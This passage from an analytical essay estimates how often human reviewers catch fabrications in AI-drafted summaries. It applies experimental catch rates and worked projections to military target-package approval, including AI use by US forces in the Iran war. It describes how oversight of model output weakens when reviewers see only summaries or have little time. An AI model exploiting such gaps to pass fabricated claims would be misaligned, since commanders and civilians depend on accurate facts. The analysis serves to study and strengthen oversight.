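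Measuring the catch rate usefully takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches a third of 20 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 100 errors it is about 9, so a small team can measure its overall rate long before it can compare individual reviewers. Someone must also record every planted error and remove any that reviewers miss before anyone acts on the summary.

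### Adding a second reviewer

If each reviewer misses two thirds of errors and the two err independently, the share that both miss is

2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%

If the second reviewer reads only the summary that the first approved, the figure stays near 67%, because they have no log to check the summary against. They might catch an internal contradiction or a detail that conflicts with what they already know, but few plausible fabrications contain either.

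Adding a second reviewer can help less when both reviewers miss the same errors, even if both have the source. Suppose every reviewer misses the same half of the errors, perhaps because the evidence is in an appendix that reviewers never open, and each catches two thirds of the rest. Each reviewer then misses two thirds of all errors, but extra reviewers help much less than they would if each reviewer's misses were independent.

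| Reviewers | Errors missed by all, if they err independently | Errors missed by all, if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 30% | 52% |
| 5 | 13% | 50% |

The experiment with AI-drafted patient messages gives a rough idea of how often two reviewers might both miss an error. If we pair its 20 physicians at random, both physicians in a pair miss an error 41% of the time when 13 of the 20 missed it, and 55% when 15 did. These physicians worked separately and could all read the patient's message. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the draft may check less, and the first may check less because someone else will look later. If this raised each reviewer's miss rate to 80%, both would miss 64% of errors, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer.

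When Fox and colleagues repeated their tests, the ordinary AI judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, so asking a judge eight times instead of once did little to help it catch omissions. When asked eight times, the best design ranked the note with an omission below the complete one in 63% of pairs, compared with 59% when asked once.

Giving the second reviewer a different job should reduce shared misses. One reviewer could check the summary against the log, while the other reads the log before the summary and lists what a summary ought to contain. The reviewer making the list would have a reason to include the ninety minutes of cloud, which the one checking the summary might never think about.

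When time is the main constraint, two reviewers can also divide the claims. Suppose a summary has 20 claims, each reviewer can verify 10, and a reviewer who checks a false claim recognises it 80% of the time. One reviewer who picks claims at random catches 40% of fabrications. Two who pick separately catch 64%, because they check some of the same claims. If they split the list instead, they catch 80% for the same amount of work.

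### Measured effects and costs

The table leaves a cell empty where no experiment discussed here measured the effect on people or the time it takes.

| Change | Measured effect | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to source passages | Correct answers where the summary was wrong: 12.5% without, 70% with (Kambhamettu and colleagues). Agreement with wrong answers: 78% without, 68% with (Kim and colleagues) | 1.1 minutes less per question with phrase links; 0.5 minutes more per wrong answer with web links | Moderate: two controlled experiments, but neither asked people to search a long source for unknown errors |
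| Arranging documents by relevance | No significant gain in finding unsupported claims (Xu, Liu and colleagues) | 4 minutes less per ten tasks | Weak: 18 people |
| Claim-by-claim check | | | Tested on AI judges only |
| Deciding first | Diagnostic score 82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first; no significant difference (Everett and colleagues) | 57 seconds more per case; not significant | Moderate for diagnosis with good advice; untested for summaries |
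| General warning | 93% said they noticed errors, compared with 81.6% without a warning | | Weak: people's own reports |
| Traffic-light ratings with general accuracy | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher | | Moderate: one randomised trial of 72 physicians, not on summaries |
| Machine checker | Hidden flaws found: 27% without, 45% with (Saunders and colleagues). Hallucinated sentences removed or rewritten: 47% without, 56% with (*CARE*) | | Moderate for total catches; no measurement of unflagged errors |
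| Planted errors | | | Untested as a way to raise catch rates for summaries |
| Second reviewer | | | Calculation only |

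## What do these studies predict for someone approving a target package?

No published experiment appears to have measured how often officers who approve military strikes catch fabrications. Any prediction has to come from comparing their task with the ones researchers have tested. That comparison depends on what the package contains and who has already read it.

### What the package contains

The US armed forces call a target package an electronic target folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *Target Development Standards* (2016) divides the folder into eight parts: the target's name and location, a written summary, images, suitable weapons, damage after a strike, related targets, the commander's objectives and any other useful information.

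Most of the prose in a target package is in the written summary, where analysts describe the target, explain what it does for the enemy, predict what a strike would achieve and list nearby civilian sites it might damage. A language model could draft any of these passages from intelligence reports, or condense the whole folder into a page for the approver. It would be less useful for the exact coordinates of an aimpoint, which only certified analysts may supply.

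The false claim that two men were armed would fit easily into a target description. The instruction's sample folders identify each source by serial number, originator and date. From those details, an approver would know which log to request but not which line in it is meant to support the word "armed".

A model may also invent a source, a problem an Air Force intelligence unit raises in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. An invented serial number, like an invented court case, is easier to catch than a real source that doesn't support the claim.

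People make mistakes in these folders too. One sample folder in the instruction is for an intercontinental missile but describes an internet router. It also places a mosque 432 feet north-west of the target in one field and 432 feet south-south-west in another. A reader could find both mistakes without opening another document, but the folder is only a template, so perhaps nobody read it closely.

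### Who reads it before the approver

The 2016 instruction requires each command to have an independent quality check on a proposed target. The next step is *vetting*, in which four intelligence agencies vote on whether the folder describes the target accurately. They are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. They consider nine elements, including the target's location, its function and the sources. An agency can agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. Routine vetting takes ten working days for a batch of about 20 targets, and expedited vetting takes up to 48 hours.

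In the next stage, *validation*, operations staff and lawyers consider whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander or a delegated general or admiral decides. Validation happens when planners add the target to a list and again before a strike.

Vetting is the stage most likely to reveal that the word "armed" was fabricated, because each agency compares the description with intelligence it produced itself. Validation is less likely to catch it, because a lawyer who accepts that the men were armed can apply the law correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

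The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lets commanders skip vetting but recommends it for targets that analysts might easily mischaracterise or that civilians may also use. Vetting every target would overload the agencies that do it, and their votes don't bind the commander.

Four votes may amount to only one check. Each agency votes within its own field and abstains if it has no relevant intelligence. If only the NGA has footage of the two men, the other three agencies can't say whether the men carried weapons.

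These documents are several years old, so current procedures may differ. They also describe a faster process, *dynamic targeting*, for targets that emerge during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Even expedited vetting can take longer than 24 hours.

### AI in the war against Iran

The US military's main AI targeting system is the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepts and documents on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which forces could strike them. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026.

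Anthropic's model Claude has powered Maven's language tools, including one that analyses uploaded documents. Accounts of its role in Iran differ. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) describes Claude as summarising intelligence from the field and generating targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an interface that helps people use Maven's other parts and doesn't recommend targets itself. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, but "the system" could mean Maven as a whole.

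None of these accounts shows that a model wrote the summary in a target package that a commander approved, though Maven's tools could probably write such a summary. The model may also have changed since then, because CSIS reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

In a video on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He named no systems and didn't say how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

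### A strike based on an outdated source

On the first day of the war on Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. More than 170 people died, most of them students (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, reported by Defense One, the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but it was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

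Defense One concludes that Maven had let targeting outpace people's ability to validate the data. That is possible, but the error was years old, and a slower campaign might have repeated it. The 2016 instruction sets a five-year limit for routine planning, so if the building was on a target list throughout that time, analysts would have been required to re-examine its images at least once after the fence went up.

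These findings do not identify a language model as a cause. A summary that called the building part of the base would have matched the outdated record, so it would not have been a fabrication, and checking it against that record would not have exposed the error. Finding the error required looking at a newer image. A reviewer who caught every fabrication could therefore still have approved this strike.

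### How long reviewers have

No public source reports how long US reviewers spent on each target in Iran. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 approvers shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Commanders may also have approved many of the targets before the war, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how long each review took.

As a campaign continues, commanders find it harder to rely on targets prepared in advance. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives Central Command's total as more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 320 a day. Vetting them all at that rate would have required 16 batches of 20 every day. Either the agencies worked much faster than the routine schedule, or commanders drew on a very large stock of vetted targets, or many targets were never vetted.

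Early reports on Israel's war in Gaza claimed that an Israeli system called Lavender generated potential targets and that its operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, consider this probably incorrect. They argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required, as set out in the rules of engagement. Defense One sides with the critics on the broader issue. It asserts that speed has outrun verification even more in the Israeli forces than in the American ones, but it gives no review times.

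These explanations are compatible, since a commander can accept a low level of certainty and also leave reviewers little time. Settling the dispute would require records of how long reviewers spent and what they opened. If they did have only ten seconds, they had time to read a sentence like the one about the armed men twice but not to search a log.

### How the approver's task differs from the experiments

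The table shows how each feature of the approver's task would probably change the catch rates from the experiments.

| Feature | Probable effect on the catch rate | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to underlying reports | Much lower if the approver reads only the summary | Moderate: a small experiment found a large benefit from links to the source |
| Time | Lower when time is short | Moderate for AI advice; untested for summaries |
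| Error prevalence | Lower if fabrications are rare | Strong for images; untested for text |
| Number of reviewers | Higher if they check separately | Calculation only |
| Accountability | Probably higher, unless superiors also punish delay | Weak: people's own accounts |
| Feedback after mistakes | Probably lower, because most mistakes stay hidden | Weak: image experiments point both ways |
| An enemy who hides or deceives | Lower | No direct test |

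Access to the source matters most for catching plausible fabrications. The physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty message drafts could see the patient's message, but an approver who sees only "two armed men" has no source to check it against. An approver who can open the log is closer to OpenAI's hired readers, who had the source and still missed most of the hidden flaws.

Adding reviewers catches more fabrications overall, but the final approver could have the lowest catch rate in the chain because the remaining fabrications are rarer and probably harder to notice. If 20 of 1,000 packages contain a fabrication and two earlier reviewers each miss two thirds of those they see, about 9 reach the approver, which is fewer than 1% of packages.

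Approvers have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment. The 2018 publication states that vetting is not meant to reduce or share the risk of a strike, so the commander remains responsible and has reason to read closely and query doubtful claims. But superiors may also hold an approver responsible for lost opportunities. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the British defence think tank RUSI, told The National that the faster tempo put more pressure on commanders to create targets quickly. In signal detection terms, that pressure would raise the threshold for objecting.

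Approvers are likely to get poor feedback. After a strike, staff assess the physical damage, the effect on the enemy, harm to civilians and how well the weapon worked. None of these assessments directly tests whether the men had been armed, and the strike may have destroyed the evidence. The error at Minab became public after the strike killed schoolchildren. If the building had been an empty warehouse, staff might have recorded the strike as a success. So approvers, like other reviewers, would hear mostly about their needless queries.

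None of the experiments tested the effects of enemy deception. An enemy can use decoys or camouflage to make the intelligence itself false, so that even a faithful summary is false. Deception also gives reviewers a reason to excuse a fabrication. If the log mentions no weapons, an officer may reason that the men had hidden them and leave "armed" in the summary. A doctor has less reason to assume that a patient is concealing a symptom that is missing from the record.

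In OpenAI's study, people hid flaws in the summaries but didn't alter the sources, so a reader who found the right passage could trust it. An intelligence officer can't always trust the source.

### Reasons to expect better results

Military review has strengths that the experiments lacked. The nine elements of vetting serve as a checklist of specific facts for reviewers to look up. A legal adviser also asks specific questions, such as what military purpose a building serves and who lives nearby. If the adviser insists on seeing the evidence for each answer, the review could expose a fabrication as well as an unlawful target.

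Other safeguards don't depend on the wording of the summary. Commands keep a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, and checking a target's coordinates against it can reveal a problem. This works only if the list is up to date. The instruction also requires staff to remove a target from the target list when the supporting intelligence is older than the command allows, and to vet and validate it again before restoring it.

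Officers who review targets are trained for the job, and the cadet experiment is some evidence that military training helps, since cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. But the cadets could check the answer in a picture. Training would help less with a fabrication that officers can check only in a report they haven't opened.

AI could also free up time for review. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven does the gathering, people could spend the saved hours comparing claims with their sources. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

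How AI summaries affect error detection depends on how commanders use the time saved. In a series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If a command keeps only the 20, far fewer people handle the original reports, so there are fewer chances to notice that a summary is wrong. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns of a similar trade of human consideration for speed. The Maven comparison measures output, so it doesn't show whether errors rose or fell.

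### The cost of rejecting sound output

A more suspicious approver would also reject more true statements, which can be as deadly as accepting a false one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

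An approver who distrusts AI might likewise dismiss a summary's correct warning that families have moved into a building. Giving officers a quick way to check the model's output is therefore more useful than telling them to doubt it.

Rejecting a valid target can also cause harm. A missile launcher may move while an analyst rechecks information that was correct, and the enemy may then fire it. The experiments can't show how to weigh that harm against a mistaken strike.

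### A projection for 1,000 packages

A worked example shows how much it matters whether reviewers open the sources. It concerns *decisive* fabrications, meaning the approver would have refused the strike without them.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Packages reviewed | 1,000 | Chosen for simple arithmetic |
| Packages with a decisive fabrication | 2%, or 20 | Invented; no public figure exists |
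| Decisive fabrications in each faulty package | One | Simplification |
| Reviewers, including the approver | Three | Simplified from US doctrine |
| Miss rate of a reviewer who checks the sources | Two thirds | Borrowed from the physicians in the message experiment |
| Miss rate of a reviewer who reads only the summary | 100% | Worst case |
| Result of a catch | Someone corrects or rejects the package | Simplification |

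If all three reviewers check the sources and their misses are independent, the number of faulty packages that pass is

20 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 5.9, or about 6

If only the first checks the sources and the other two read the summary, the number is

20 × 2/3 × 1 × 1 = 13.3, or about 13

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many faulty packages any military approves. Multiplying the results by the number of targets struck in Iran would be a mistake, because nobody has published how many of those packages a model summarised, how often its summaries were wrong or how well anyone checked them.

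The next table changes one or two inputs at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Faulty packages passed if all reviewers check the sources | Faulty packages passed if only the first does |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.9 | 13.3 |
| 0.5% of packages are faulty | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 5% are faulty | 14.8 | 33.3 |
| Reviewers who check miss one third | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| Reviewers who check miss 90% | 14.6 | 18.0 |
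| 0.5% are faulty and reviewers who check miss 90% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Five reviewers instead of three | 2.6 | 13.3 |

The 100% miss rate for reviewers who see only the summary is slightly too high. If each of the two later reviewers caught a tenth of the remaining fabrications, about 11 faulty packages would pass instead of 13.

Assuming that reviewers miss fabrications independently of one another is too optimistic. If half of the fabrications were ones no reviewer would notice, and each reviewer still missed two thirds overall, about 10 would get past all three reviewers even if they all checked the sources. The two changes nearly close the gap between the columns, so checking the sources helps much less if every reviewer overlooks the same things in them.

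If 0.5% of packages are faulty and the miss rate is 90%, fewer faulty packages pass than in the original example. But if the command also approved four times as many packages, about 15 faulty ones would pass with all three reviewers checking the sources, compared with 6 originally.

To include false alarms in the example, suppose each of the three reviewers independently objects to 5% of the 980 sound packages. About 140 sound packages would then draw at least one objection, while the reviewers would stop 14 faulty ones. Ten needless queries for each faulty package stopped may be acceptable if a query takes five minutes but too many if it takes two days.

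### What a signature shows

The Pentagon defends its use of AI largely on the grounds that people approve the strikes. Cooper repeated at a briefing on 16 April that humans are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Critics reply that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp, Tech Brew reports. Neither side has published a catch rate, and a signature on an approval doesn't show which side is right.

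In the worked example, one package in 50 contains a decisive fabrication before review. If all three reviewers check the sources and reject no sound packages, about one in 166 approved packages still contains such a fabrication. If only the first reviewer checks the sources, the figure is about one in 75. Every approved package has three approvals in both cases, but the second and third lower the risk only if those reviewers check the sources.

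A signature still identifies who had the authority to refuse and who must answer for the decision. Commanders have always relied on their staff for facts, and an approver can properly weigh military need against civilian harm using facts that others have checked. But if nobody on the staff has compared the model's summary with the reports, the approver controls the decision to strike but not the accuracy of the facts behind it. An organisation that counts signatures as human control would need to know, for each one, who opened the sources and whether they had time to read them.
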